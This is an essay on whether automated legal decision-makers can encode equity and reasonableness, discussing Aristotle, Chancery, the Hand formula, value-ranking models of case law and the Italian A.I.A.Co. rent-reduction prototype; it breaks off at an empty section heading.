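# Whether equity and reasonableness can be encoded in an automated legal decision-maker

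## Equity, reasonableness and what it means to encode them

Courts use the ideas of equity and reasonableness to exercise judgement when applying general law. Equity, in its oldest legal sense, means correcting a general rule where applying it to a particular case would be unjust. Lawyers also use the word for the body of English-derived law that grew out of this practice. Neither sense concerns equality between social groups. Reasonableness tests whether conduct, a belief or a contract term meets a shared community standard. For instance, a driver owes other people reasonable care, and a jury may convict only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt.

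An automated legal decision-maker is a program that settles a legal dispute or claim itself, rather than helping a human to settle it. To encode equity or reasonableness in such a program is to get that value into it somehow. How hard this is depends on what equity and reasonableness involve, which people have long disagreed about.

### Aristotle on why general laws fail

Courts still cite the account of equity in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC. It takes up less than two pages of *Book 5*, which deals with justice. Aristotle asks how the equitable and the just can both be good, as people's praise for them implies, when the two seem to differ. He answers that the equitable is just, and is better than the kind of justice that consists in following the law. He calls it "a correction of law where it is defective owing to its universality".

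Aristotle argues that every law is general, but that on some matters no general statement is correct. A lawgiver who must still legislate on them goes by what holds for the most part, knowing that the result will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle attributes the error to the subject matter, human action, which does not fit general statements, rather than to the law or the lawgiver. When an exceptional case arises, the right course is to decide it as the lawgiver would have done had he been present. Aristotle compares decrees, which are one-off rulings for matters on which no law is possible, to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bends to the shape of the stone. Later writers apply the image to equity as a whole.

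Aristotle's own example, from the *Rhetoric*, is more useful than the ruler. In Zahnd's retelling (*The Application of Universal Laws to Particular Cases*, 1996), a legislature makes it an offence to wound someone with an iron instrument of any size or kind, because it could never list them all. A man wearing an iron ring then strikes somebody. He is guilty under the written law, but equity acquits him. The wording is clear and the ring is certainly iron, so the judge has to see that the lawgiver never meant to cover this case. Zahnd separates this from Aristotle's other kind of gap, where no law covers the case at all. A missing law is easy to notice, but the text alone doesn't show that a law covers too much.

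On the usual reading of Aristotle, which the legal philosopher John Gardner defended, equity allows judges to depart from the law to do justice. Beever (2004), in *Aristotle on Equity, Law, and Justice*, argues that Aristotle cannot have meant this. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle distinguishes the arbitrator, who goes by the equity of a case, from the judge, who goes by strict law, and says that people invented arbitration to give equity its full power. Beever argues that if every judge could correct the law in the name of justice, judges and arbitrators would differ only in degree. Aristotle also warned against changing laws lightly, which fits poorly with letting judges routinely depart from them. Beever's reading has some support in the text, though the tradition mostly allowed judges to depart from the law for the sake of justice.

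Aristotle's judge asks what the lawgiver would have said. Thomas Aquinas, who helped bring Aristotle back into European thought in the thirteenth century, instead told judges to set aside the letter of the law and follow justice and the common good. Zahnd observes that this leaves more to the judge. A program that follows Aristotle needs evidence of what a legislature was trying to do, while one that follows Aquinas needs some account of justice.

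Judges have split along similar lines in real cases, such as *Riggs v. Palmer* (New York, 1889). A sixteen-year-old had murdered his grandfather to get his inheritance sooner. Read literally, the statutes on wills gave it to him. The majority invoked Aristotle and refused to let him inherit. Judge Gray dissented, writing that he would gladly follow his conscience if the law had left a gap, but he could find none.

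### The Court of Chancery

In England, a court called the Chancery came to administer equity. Smith (2021) gives the usual account in *Equity as Meta-Law*. By the early fourteenth century the Lord Chancellor, the "keeper of the King's conscience", was beginning to act as a judge, and people who could not get justice from the ordinary courts petitioned him. The early chancellors were clerics and drew on Roman and church law. The Chancery could not change the law, but it could order a person not to use a legal right unfairly and hold that person in contempt for disobeying.

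Smith gives the example of a creditor who accepts payment and promises not to sue, while the debtor neglects to have the debt formally cancelled. At law the debt still stands and the creditor can collect a second time, but Chancery would forbid him to. The rule about formalities survives and still applies to most debts.

Over the centuries the chancellors' decisions settled into doctrine, and lawyers summarized much of it in maxims. One is that whoever comes to equity must come with clean hands, meaning that the court will not help a claimant who has behaved wrongfully in the same affair. Another is that equity looks to substance rather than form, which is roughly why the debtor in Smith's example wins. Neither maxim is a rule with fixed conditions, so somebody still has to decide which misconduct counts and how closely it must relate to the claim. Many lawyers therefore dismiss the maxims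 as empty, but Smith takes them as signals that the court has moved to a different level of reasoning, where it examines how someone is using the law.

John Selden, a seventeenth-century English jurist, complained that equity depended on the conscience of whoever happened to be Chancellor. In the entry *Equity* of his *Table Talk*, printed in 1689, he compared this to making the Chancellor's foot the unit of length: "One Chancellor has a long Foot, another a short Foot". Even if all chancellors were wise, they might still differ, and the outcome of a case would then depend on who was sitting. Unwanted variation between decisions in like cases is now called noise, and reducing it remains one of the better reasons for wanting a program. Some philosophers go further than Selden and reject equity outright.

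Most common-law countries have since merged the two sets of courts, so that the same judge applies law and equity. Smith thinks the merger hid what equity is for. He calls it meta-law, law that takes other law as its input, and compares it to a thermostat, which acts on a heating system that runs without reference to it. In his account, courts apply ordinary rules unless something such as bad faith or disproportionate hardship triggers closer scrutiny. *The Equity in Corporate Law*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, finds the same structure in a doctrine that Delaware courts apply to company directors, under which "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible".

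A layer of rules with a second layer above it that is activated only by certain signals seems feasible to build, but the signals are hard to specify. For Smith, equity typically targets opportunists, who use rules in ways nobody foresaw, and Raz (2024) likewise describes equity as a response to unpredictable situations in which law alone would give plainly unjust results. A list of triggers written in advance covers only the tricks already known. Adding "bad faith" as a trigger would cover new ones too, but the program would then have to recognise bad faith.

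### Rules and standards

Equity corrects rules, which fix their conditions in advance, often with a number. But much of the law consists of standards, which already leave the evaluation to whoever applies them. Montana, for example, has used both a rule and a standard to limit speed on the same roads.

In the 1990s Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars. Its statute required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper", taking into account traffic, brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the grade and width of the road, its surface and the view ahead. The Montana Supreme Court describes one case under this statute in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998). At about eight on a Sunday morning in March 1996, a patrolman followed Rudy Stanko for eight miles along a dry, nearly empty highway as Stanko drove a new Camaro at a steady 85 miles per hour. The road was narrow,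 with hills, curves and occasional frost heaves. The officer thought 85 was unreasonable there and wrote a ticket, but offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. Two juries in turn convicted Stanko.

On appeal, the judges asked Montana's Attorney General how fast a driver with a sound car could go on a clear day and an open road and be sure of obeying the law. He answered that it depended. About 190 officers patrolled the roads, each using individual judgement. The court struck the provision down by four votes to three as too vague for a criminal penalty, partly because the statute listed factors without indicating how to weigh them, as Deseret News reported in *Montana's Speed Law Too Vague, Court Says* (1998). The state then adopted a numerical limit, which Deseret News gave in *Sky No Longer the Limit on Montanabahn* as 75 miles per hour on interstates, day and night.

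Both juries had applied the standard and reached the same result. The court objected that drivers could not know beforehand how it would apply and that nothing made officers enforce it consistently. But the court left Montana's offences of reckless and careless driving in place, and those are standards too, so the case should not be read as a ruling against standards in general. Vagueness challenges seldom succeed, as Sheppard (2021) points out in *The Reasonableness Machine*, and the doctrine matters mainly for criminal law and restrictions on speech.

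In his article on automating the test of reasonable care, Sheppard treats the choice between rules and standards as a choice about who works out how the law applies, and when. Legislators who write a rule must foresee the cases it will cover, while those who write a standard leave that work to judges and juries, who deal with one set of facts at a time. Rules are therefore usually considered easy to automate. A speed limit, for example, can be coded as a command to impose the penalty if the recorded speed exceeds the limit. But Sheppard cites an experiment in which fifty-two programmers had to turn traffic laws into code, and its organisers found that even seemingly simple laws forced the programmers to make assumptions of their own.

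### The reasonable person

The best-known standard in the common law is the one for negligence. A court measures the defendant against the reasonable person, an imaginary, careful member of the community. Baron Alderson, a nineteenth-century English judge, gave the classic definition in a case about a water company and an unusually hard frost. He defined negligence as failing to do what a reasonable man, "guided upon those considerations which ordinarily regulate the conduct of human ...", would do, or doing what a prudent and reasonable man would not (reprinted in CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of a free American casebook). Jurors today get a quite similar definition. The Wisconsin instruction in the earlier edition of CALI's *Negligence* defines ordinary care as the care a reasonable person would use in similar circumstances, and leaves jurors to decide most of what that care requires.

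In Alderson's sentence, "ordinarily" suggests that the reasonable man does what people usually do, whereas "prudent" suggests that he does what they should. Lawyers have never settled which is correct. Jaeger (2021) sorts the proposed definitions into empirical, principle-based and hybrid ones. Empirical definitions treat the reasonable person as the average person or the person people aspire to be, while principle-based definitions start from an ethical or economic theory. Miller and Perry (2012), in *The Reasonable Person*, argue that only definitions based on a normative commitment are logically acceptable. Tobia (2018) tested the question on lay people in an experiment.

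In *Reasonableness and Objectivity* (1999), the Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick put reasonableness nearer the evaluative end. He argued that a judge who finds that a manufacturer took less than reasonable care is evaluating that care, not describing it. His reasonable person is an ideal deliberator who attends to serious risks, ignores fanciful ones, considers the situation from other people's positions as well as his own, and gives each competing interest its due weight. Real people act reasonably to the extent that they do what such deliberation would have led them to do, whether by luck or by judgement. The standard is objective because everyone must meet it, including a defendant with weak abilities who did his honest best. But a particular judge must still use their own judgement to apply it, much as a race needs a line judge to decide who crossed the line first.

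MacCormick also thought that careful people can weigh the same factors differently without any of them being unreasonable. Many questions have a range of reasonable answers, and anyone can dismiss the answers outside that range. This complicates any test of a program, because if a judge finds a driver careless and the program does not, the program may be wrong, or it may be a case on which two good judges would differ.

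The range varies because courts narrow it. MacCormick discusses a New York case in which a landlord, Yeshiva University, had agreed not to withhold consent to a sublease unreasonably, then refused a birth-control organisation on ideological grounds. The judge ruled that only objective grounds counted, such as the subtenant's finances, its suitability for the building and the legality of the use. After such a ruling, much of the test for reasonableness is a checklist, but the checklist does not specify how weak a subtenant's finances must be to justify refusal.

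Benjamin Zipursky, a scholar of tort law (the law of civil wrongs), distrusts general accounts of this sort, including MacCormick's. In *Reasonableness In and Out of Negligence Law*, Zipursky (2015) grants that "reasonable" is vague, though not meaningless, and shows that it is also ambiguous because its meaning changes with its use. Twelve dollars is a reasonable price for a large pizza but not for a loaf of bread, where "reasonable" means "not excessive". In a bankruptcy statute, "reasonably necessary" merely softens "necessary". In negligence, Zipursky argues, the core idea is the ordinary care of a prudent person, and theorists go wrong when they turn it into a calculation of which risks are worth running. If he is right, training a program to identify reasonable prices would teach it very little about reasonable care.

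The calculation he has in mind is the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, failing to take a precaution is unreasonable when the burden of the precaution (*B*) is less than the probability of harm without it (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *PL*. According to Jaeger's *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), the main rivals of this economic reading draw on Kant. On these views, people act unreasonably when they impose significant risks on others without consent, and the burden of the precaution matters little or not at all.

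How these disputes are resolved determines what a programmer would be trying to encode. Suppose every firm in a trade skips an inexpensive safety check. A program that equates the reasonable with the average would clear all of them, one that runs the Hand formula would probably condemn them, and a Kantian program's verdict would depend on how large the risk was. Sheppard expects people who want automation to favour whichever reading is easiest to compute, such as averages, even if few lawyers accept it. Because a standard is open-ended, this change could pass as interpretation, whereas a similar change to a rule would look like an amendment.

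### One ability or two

Smith lists the confusion of equity with standards among the unhappy results of merging the courts, and the difference matters for programs. Suppose a driver rushes an injured passenger to hospital. If she is charged with driving without reasonable care, the emergency is one more circumstance to weigh, and a judge who acquits her has applied the law. If she is charged with exceeding 75 miles per hour, and the legislature wrote no exception for emergencies, she is guilty under the rule. To let her off, a judge has to override the rule, declining to apply it to a case it validly covers because something else weighs against it. Equity, at least on Gardner's reading, calls for overrides of this kind, while reasonableness calls for filling in a standard.

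A program might handle reasonableness but not equity, or the reverse. When the test is reasonableness, the word appears in the statute or the jury instruction, so the program can detect that it has to evaluate something, and a long record of verdicts shows how people have done it. The wording of an ordinary rule doesn't mark the cases that call for equity, so the program would have to detect them by itself. A program that predicted verdicts on careless driving almost perfectly could still convict the man with the iron ring. Conversely, a program might reliably catch blatant cases, such as the creditor who collects a debt twice, but do badly on the close questions of care over which jurors disagree.

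### Writing, learning and instructing

There are three ways to encode a value, and builders can combine them. The first is to write it into the program explicitly, as conditions, weights or ranked reasons. The 75-mile limit needs only one comparison. For Montana's older statute, a programmer would have to supply the weights that the legislature left out, and so would settle the policy question that the court did not want to leave to patrolmen. But anyone could then read and contest those weights.

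Engineers can instead have the program learn the value from human decisions. They give it past cases with their outcomes and adjust it until its answers match, so nobody has to define reasonable care. But the program also learns whatever else influenced the people who decided those cases. In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, Robert Buckland, a part-time criminal judge and former Lord Chancellor, imagines a system trained on past asylum rulings. If the judges were biased against applicants from Chad, he writes, the system will find the bias and repeat it, and its own rulings may then be used in the next round of training.

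The newest method is to instruct a language model in words, much as a judge instructs a jury. A language model is an AI system, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, trained on large amounts of text to produce text. One could give it the Wisconsin definition of ordinary care unchanged. Those few words do not fully specify the standard, so the model draws on its training to apply them, just as jurors draw on their lives in a community. This method therefore still relies partly on learning, though indirectly, from a mass of writing in which court decisions are only a small part.

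Whichever method a builder picks, a program that can decide cases may not decide them well. In Sheppard's deliberately silly example, courts could install automated wheels of fortune at very little cost and settle every dispute by a spin. The wheels would decide cases, but nobody would think they decided them well. Calling any program better than the wheel requires a measure, and lawyers already disagree about the obvious candidates, such as agreement with jurors, agreement with judges, and fidelity to some theory of reasonable care.

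Whether a program's decisions should bind anyone is a separate question from how good they are. Sheppard argues that replacing the jury with a machine would take away one of the ways citizens deliberate and take part in government, however good the machine's verdicts were. Conversely, two traders might agree to let a mediocre program settle the small claims between them, as Athenians in a private dispute could agree on an arbitrator, and its rulings would bind them because they had agreed to it.

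## The view that values can be written as formulas and ranked reasons

A court that finds a driver careless has weighed the danger against the trouble of avoiding it, whether or not it explains how. People who favour writing values into a program think that someone can write these weights down. The weights would then be the same for every litigant, which would meet Selden's complaint that equity varied with the Chancellor. A lawyer who thought a weight was wrong could also point to it and argue for another, which is impossible when the weight is only in a juror's head. Supporters can accept that a formula contains value judgements, because they think that somebody makes those judgements anyway and should make them openly.

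### The Hand formula

The best-known candidate is the Hand formula, *B* < *PL*, which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Judge Learned Hand stated it in 1947 in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a dispute over a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore.

Suppose a shop has a worn staircase. Replacing it would cost $4,000 and prevent any fall, and a fall would cause a loss of $300,000. If the chance of a fall is 1%, the expected loss is $3,000, which is less than the price of new stairs, so a shopkeeper who keeps the old ones is not negligent. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is $6,000, and the shopkeeper is negligent. The threshold is about 1.33%, and an engineer's report could in principle show whether the chance of a fall was above or below it.

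Part of the $300,000 was for pain, which has no market price, and an assessor who takes pain more seriously might put the whole loss at $500,000. With the chance still at 1%, the expected loss is then $5,000, and the shopkeeper is negligent. The same is true for any figure above $400,000. An engineer could not settle the disagreement, because the two assessors agree about every physical fact and disagree about what pain is worth. A computer can do the multiplication, but the figure it is given for the loss already includes a value judgement.

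Hand knew this, and wrote in a 1940 opinion quoted by Sheppard that a solution "always involves some preference, or choice between incommensurables", meaning goods with no common measure. Richard Posner, a judge and a leading economic analyst of law, wrote in 1987 that litigants don't usually give jurors the figures the formula requires, so the formula is more useful for analysis than in practice.

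The inputs can also introduce injustice. Since *L* normally includes lost earnings, the same 1% risk from the same stairs could be negligent towards a surgeon, whose fall would cost $500,000, and acceptable towards a cleaner, whose fall would cost $300,000. Damages awards already favour the rich in this way, as Sheppard notes, but the formula extends the bias to whether the defendant did anything wrong.

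A defender of explicit encoding can accept all this. A legislature that dislikes the result for the cleaner can require the program to use one value of *L* for everybody, much as American agencies use a single figure for a life saved when they decide whether a safety regulation is worth its cost. Jurors who set a low value on a cleaner's pain leave no record that anyone could correct. I think this is the best argument for the formula, but it shows only that people could inspect the value judgement. The formula might still be the wrong account of reasonable care.

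### Five readings of the reasonable person

Sheppard compares how hard it would be to automate the Hand formula and four other readings of reasonable care. He imagines that human jurors still establish what happened and that the machine decides only whether the defendant's conduct fell short of reasonable care. For each reading, he considers what data the program would need, how reliably it could use them, and how well the reading fits American law. He relies on Patrick Kelley and Laurel Wendt's review of model jury instructions across all fifty states to assess the legal fit.

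On the average-conduct reading, the program compares the defendant's conduct with what people usually do in the same circumstances. The data for driving largely exist. Modern cars record speed, braking and steering, and weather stations log the conditions, so a program could work out the usual speed on a wet bend. Other activities leave few records. Sheppard mentions fairground ride operators, who ought to look up at the riders every so often, and a child in Michigan whose lawnmower allegedly threw debris at someone. The court found no breach, noting that the child had inspected the grass first, but no database shows how often people inspect lawns. This reading also fits the law poorly, since no state's model instruction mentions average conduct and only South Carolina's refers to the average person.

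The Hand formula needs prices, probabilities and the size of losses. Insurers hold much of this data but guard it as a trade secret. Sheppard thinks the formula handles rare accidents better than averages do, because multiplying an uncertain price by a small probability shrinks the error. This is true of errors in the size of the loss (*L*), but the formula doesn't multiply the cost of the precaution (*B*) by anything, and the probability (*P*) of a rare accident is itself hard to estimate. Many states use a cost-benefit test for badly designed products, but only Louisiana has embraced the formula for ordinary negligence. Experiments also suggest that lay people mostly ignore whether a precaution was worth its cost.

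On the conventional reading, reasonable care is what the defendant's community both does and expects. The program has to identify the relevant community and establish that most of its members take the precaution in question and that most also expect and prefer others to take it. Expectation separates a convention from a habit. Most people in a town may walk to the station on the left side of the street, but nobody would criticise someone who walked on the right. To find out what people expect, the program would have to interpret what they write. Kelley and Wendt argue that this reading fits the model instructions best, since phrases such as "ordinary care" seem to refer jurors to a standard the community already has. A standard taken from the community's practices and expectations would also include any prejudices they contain.

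Under moral readings of negligence, the decision-maker asks what the defendant ought to have done. Sheppard considers these readings the hardest to automate. Programmers have written moral algorithms for narrow problems. Derek Leben's, for instance, uses John Rawls's philosophy to choose between collisions when a self-driving car can't avoid them all. But negligence covers nearly everything people do, and some theorists deny that the values involved will fit a formula. Zipursky sets the right not to be injured against the freedom to act, without adding up anyone's well-being. The model jury instructions don't mention fault or right and wrong, although jurors evidently think about them.

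Sheppard describes a "deflationary" reading of reasonable care, in which a program predicts what a jury would do without working out what the term means. The program needs only past verdicts and the details of those cases. If it replaced juries, however, there would be no new verdicts to learn from, and its predictions would slowly go out of date. No court instructs jurors to decide by predicting their own decision, and Sheppard calls the idea "political kryptonite".

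He ranks the five readings as follows, with 1 as the best, and adds that the reliability of the deflationary reading is deeply uncertain.

| Reading | What the program must find out | Data | Reliability | Fit with law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average conduct | What people usually do | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Hand formula | Cost, probability and size of loss | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Conventional | What the community does and expects | 4 | 4 | 1 |
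| Moral | What the defendant ought to have done | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Deflationary | What a jury would decide | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Average conduct and the Hand formula are the easiest readings of reasonableness to program, and both rank higher on technical feasibility than on fit with the law. But the technical rankings are out of date. Sheppard once asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to set an alarm "at a reasonable wake-up time", and it could only prompt him for a time. He also cited a forecast that significant progress on context-dependent meaning was more than thirty years away. Today's language models readily handle requests like his, and they make it far easier to infer a community's expectations from its members' writing. The formulas' fit with the law has not improved comparably. Since machines can now apply other readings too, the case for the formulas has to rest mainly on people's ability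 to inspect them.

Sheppard warned that lawmakers may bend the law towards whichever reading is easiest to code. He argued that automation depends on the pace of technology, its perceived benefits and people's willingness to accept a different or lower standard of performance, and that more willingness can make up for slow technology. For the foreseeable future, he expected lawmakers who wanted automation and cared less about legal fit to prefer the Hand formula. If cheaper technology now makes conventional readings feasible to code, lawmakers have less reason to settle for the formula.

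Sheppard thinks the jury would be lost whichever reading is chosen. Michigan's model instruction tells jurors that the law does not say what a reasonably careful person would do, and adds, "That is for you to decide." Sheppard argues that this openness makes jurors something like legislators for a single case, while the word "reasonably" nudges them to give reasons that others could accept. He doubts that anyone designed the test for this purpose. He also reports the doubts of another scholar, Jason Solomon, who cites evidence that men and people in high-status jobs dominate the discussion. The loss would be largely an American one, because in most countries judges decide civil negligence claims without a jury.

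### Ranked values in the wild-animal cases

The Hand formula needs numbers, but lawyers more often give reasons and argue that one outweighs another. Since the 1990s, researchers in AI and law have tried to program this kind of argument, and often test their models on three old cases about wild animals.

In *Pierson v. Post* (New York, 1805), Post was hunting a fox with hounds on open land when Pierson, who knew of the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. Post sued and lost on appeal. In *Keeble v. Hickeringill* (England, 1707), Keeble made money by luring ducks to a pond on his own land, and Hickeringill fired guns to scare them away. Keeble won. In *Young v. Hitchens* (England, 1844), Young had almost closed his net around a shoal of fish when Hitchens, a rival fisherman, went in through the gap and caught them. Young lost.

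Earlier programs described each case by its factors, which are typical facts that favour one side. In *Representing Teleological Structure in Case-Based Legal Reasoning* (1993), the legal scholar Don Berman and the computer scientist Carole Hafner argued that a list of factors is little help when factors conflict, because it does not explain why each factor favours a side. They proposed adding the purposes that a decision serves. Bench-Capon took up the idea in *Truth and Consequence* (2001) and argued that attention to social purposes gives precedents more predictive power. Bench-Capon and Sartor then made the idea part of a formal model in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values* (2003). In their model, reasoning with cases means building a theory of the earlier decisions, evaluating it and applying it to a new case.

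A simplified version of the model first lists the factors on each side, then attaches to each factor the value that a decision for that side would promote. None of the plaintiffs in these cases had yet taken possession of the animals they were suing over. A decision against such a plaintiff promotes certainty, because possession is fairly easy to prove and a looser test would bring more lawsuits. A decision for someone who was earning a living promotes productive work, and one for someone acting on his own land promotes security of property.

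| Case | For the first hunter | For the rival | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pierson v. Post* | None | No possession (certainty) | Rival |
| *Keeble v. Hickeringill* | Livelihood (productive work); own land (security of property) | No possession (certainty) | First hunter |
| *Young v. Hitchens* | Livelihood (productive work) | No possession (certainty); rival's livelihood (productive work) | Rival |

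The next step is to rank the values. If productive work ranks above certainty, Keeble wins because his livelihood outweighs his lack of possession. In *Young*, productive work favours both fishermen equally, so certainty decides the case for Hitchens. In *Pierson*, certainty is the only relevant value, and Post loses. This ranking gives the historical result in all three cases. If certainty ranks first instead, the rival wins every time on the same facts, and Keeble loses a case that he in fact won.

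A program can also infer how courts rank values from their decisions. If ruling for each side would promote a different set of values, the program infers that the court preferred the set its decision promoted. From *Keeble*, it infers that productive work and security of property together outrank certainty. That case doesn't show whether productive work would have been enough without the land.

This gap leaves room for a second theory, in which certainty outranks productive work alone, but productive work and security of property together outrank certainty. This theory also fits all three decisions, even without counting Hitchens's livelihood. If a passer-by shoots a fox for fun while a professional trapper is chasing it across open land, the trapper wins under the first theory and the passer-by wins under the second. The precedents don't settle this case, so whoever writes the program has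 to choose. A judge would have to choose too, and MacCormick would expect careful judges to disagree.

The judges in *Pierson* disagreed about values. The majority wanted a clear test that would keep the peace. Judge Livingston, in dissent, thought foxes were a pest to farmers and that the law should encourage people to hunt them. If the programmer adds the value of encouraging fox hunting and ranks it above certainty, the program decides for Post.

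The usual way to make such a dispute precise is a value-based argumentation framework. *Persuasion and Value in Legal Argument* applies one to a body of case law. The framework consists of a set of arguments, a record of which arguments attack which, and a value for each argument. An audience is a ranking of the values. Argument *X* defeats argument *Y* for an audience if *X* attacks *Y* and the audience does not rank *Y*'s value above *X*'s. An argument stands if every argument that defeats it is itself defeated by an argument that stands.

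In *Keeble*, one argument is that Keeble should win because he was earning a living, and the opposing argument is that he should lose because he never possessed the ducks. The two arguments attack each other. For an audience that ranks productive work above certainty, only Keeble's attack succeeds, so only his argument stands. For an audience with the opposite ranking, only Hickeringill's argument stands. If the audience ranks neither value higher, each argument defeats the other. The program can then report that the result depends on a missing ranking, which a court might find more useful than a confident guess.

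The framework also explains each result. In *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law*, Bench-Capon says he thinks the explanation matters more in law than the result itself. He contrasts hand-built models with a program that learned to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and was right 79% of the time. Its only explanations were lists of heavily weighted words, and one list included "January" and "February". By his account, hand-built models are often right more than 90% of the time. They also need few cases, and researchers have built reasonable theories of the wild-animal cases from about half a dozen.

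That comparison makes the hand-built models look somewhat better than they are, because in many of the experiments people had already read the cases and marked the factors. Identifying factors can be the hardest part. Young's net was almost closed, and a judge who thought that close enough to possession would have removed the main factor against him before anyone ranked a value. Machine explanations are also no longer limited to lists of words, since a language model will write a fluent justification for any verdict. But that justification may have little to do with how the model reached its answer, whereas the ranked model's explanation is the computation that produced its result.

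An obvious design combines a language model with a ranking written by people. The model could read the file and propose the factors, which the parties could dispute, and the ranking would then decide the case. The value judgement would still be written down, and the program could handle ordinary documents. Somebody would still need to check the factors, because a slanted description of the facts can decide a case just as a slanted ranking can.

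The earlier examples filled in unsettled law, but the same method can represent equity. Smith's creditor wants to collect the same debt twice. He can argue that the debt still stands because nobody cancelled it formally, which appeals to the value of certainty. The opposing argument, that he took the money and promised not to sue, appeals to good faith. Chancery ranked good faith higher. But if good faith came first in every case, the formalities would give debtors and creditors little certainty, so the ranking has to vary with the context. Programmers can write rankings that do this, but someone must specify the contexts and later decide who may revise them.

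### Specific directives in place of standards

A ranking of values doesn't help a driver decide on the spot what speed is reasonable. Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, propose that machines turn general aims into very many specific commands, called micro-directives. A legislature would set a goal, such as fewer road deaths. Software would predict which conduct best served that goal in each set of circumstances and tell the person what to do at that moment.

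In Montana, Rudy Stanko had only the words "reasonable and proper" to guide him. Under this proposal, his dashboard might have shown a speed limit calculated for that stretch of road, the weather that morning and the state of his brakes. The limit would have been as sensitive to circumstances as the old standard, and he would have known it beforehand. Casey and Niblett promise "the benefits of both rules and standards without the costs of either".

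According to Sheppard, Casey and Niblett expect the change to be gradual. Legislatures would keep passing standards, regulators would use machines to translate them into commands, and data on how people responded would improve the next set of commands. Judges would matter less and less. Casey and Niblett see this as a gain because there would be "no chance of judges introducing bias or incompetence".

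The main reply is that someone still has to make a value judgement when setting the goal. Nobody wants to minimize road deaths regardless of the consequences, since that would mean banning driving. Someone therefore has to decide how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety, which is the problem of valuing *L* again. Juries decided this case by case under the old standard, sometimes inconsistently, whereas officials would decide it once for everybody under the new system. That might be fairer, but an error would also affect everybody.

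Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same technology. It argues that computation makes standards more attractive relative to fixed rules, because better legal search and prediction make it easier to foresee how courts will apply a standard. On this view, Montana could have kept its statute, and Stanko's dashboard could have shown him a prediction, not binding on the court, of the speed at which a jury was likely to convict him.

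The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, whom Sheppard quotes, gives another reason to keep standards. Working out what is reasonable makes people think about the purposes of the law and how they treat one another, which a driver doesn't need to do when obeying a number on the dashboard.

Micro-directives would reduce the need for equity without removing it. A rule written for one road on one morning covers far fewer cases than a statute, so it will give the wrong result less often. In the extreme case, each situation would have its own command, much like the decrees Aristotle compared to the builders' bending ruler. But the software can adjust only to what it detects. If a driver is rushing an injured passenger to hospital and the car doesn't register the injury, the dashboard will show the ordinary speed limit, and somebody will still have to decide whether to excuse her for breaking it.

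### An Italian program for equitable rents

An Italian team has built a working prototype for a much narrower task. When the government closed businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic, many tenants could not pay their rent. The Italian Civil Code offered ways to end a contract after such an event but no express general duty to renegotiate it. Many judges nonetheless reduced rents, some by inferring such a duty from the principle of good faith. This was equity in something like Aristotle's sense, since an unforeseen situation had led judges to depart from the general rule that tenants owe the agreed rent. The judges had no common measure for how much to reduce the rent.

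*Artificial Intelligence and Renegotiation of Commercial Lease Contracts Affected by Pandemic-Related Contingencies* (Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues, 2022) describes a program, A.I.A.Co., that proposes new terms for such leases. Legal scholars worked with a small group of judges and studied published decisions to choose 25 facts that usually matter. These include the monthly rent, the share of income the tenant lost, any state support the tenant received, and how much of the landlord's income comes from the rent.

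The team had too few suitable documents for training, so it generated 600 fictional cases by varying these facts within realistic limits. In one, Marco Rossi runs a sports centre in Bari and pays €5,600 a month in rent. His income fell by 85% for nine months. He received no income support but got a tax credit worth 60% of the rent he paid. The rent makes up 65% of the landlord's annual income. The team sent the cases to a panel of 30 judges, who could refuse to reduce the rent or reduce it by 5% to 100%, and received 557 answers.

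The team then trained several models to predict the judges' percentages from the facts. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It missed the judge's figure by about 11 percentage points on average, or roughly €600 a month for Rossi's rent. The team seems to have obtained only one answer per case, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from the model and how much from disagreement among judges, since two judges who read Rossi's file might well differ by 11 points.

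People chose the facts that A.I.A.Co. uses, and the program learned from judges how to weight them. Parton and colleagues considered a spreadsheet with rules and weights fixed by experts, but preferred to learn them. Their results offer some support for the spreadsheet, because a linear model, which multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds up the products, did about as well as the random forest. Anyone can read the linear model's weights from a single page. The team kept the more complicated random forest because it hopes to move on to harder problems, such as maintenance after divorce.

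A random forest is hard to interpret directly, so the team used SHAP, which estimates how much each fact contributed to a prediction. The tenant's loss of income, the amount of support and the monthly rent together accounted for more than 71% of the result. In a survey of 138 people with legal backgrounds, the judges were noticeably more confident in a proposed reduction after seeing such an explanation, while some other groups hardly changed their minds. The participants assessed one fictional case, and their greater confidence doesn't show that the reduction was right.

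The human judge still makes the decision. Parton and colleagues call the program's figure a "second opinion" and compare it to the tables that Italian courts use for non-financial damages, which a judge may depart from by giving reasons. A judge who accepts the figure must still justify it and correct for any bias in the program. The parties can also use the figure to settle out of court. The 2022 version of A.I.A.Co. could not read the parties' submissions, so someone had to enter the facts by hand.

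A reviewer raised the deeper objection that exceptional events seem poorly suited to automatic prediction. The team replied that A.I.A.Co. does not predict emergencies and only proposes fair terms after one has happened, and it left the wider question to future research. The reply works for a tenant whose hardship shows up in the 25 facts. But if a landlord had promised by telephone to waive the rent, and the tenant had kept the business open because of that promise, the program would propose the same figure as it would without the call.

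## The view that values can be learned and only decisions matter

A juror who finds a driver careless can usually give a reason, but few jurors could say how much the wet road counted compared with the driver's speed. People who favour learning think nobody has to specify how much each factor counts, because a system can learn the pattern from verdicts, court opinions and ordinary writing. Many of them also think that how a program reaches a decision doesn't matter if the decision is good enough. This second claim needs its own defence, since someone could accept that machines learn the pattern and still want a human judge.

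### Learning the weights from decided cases

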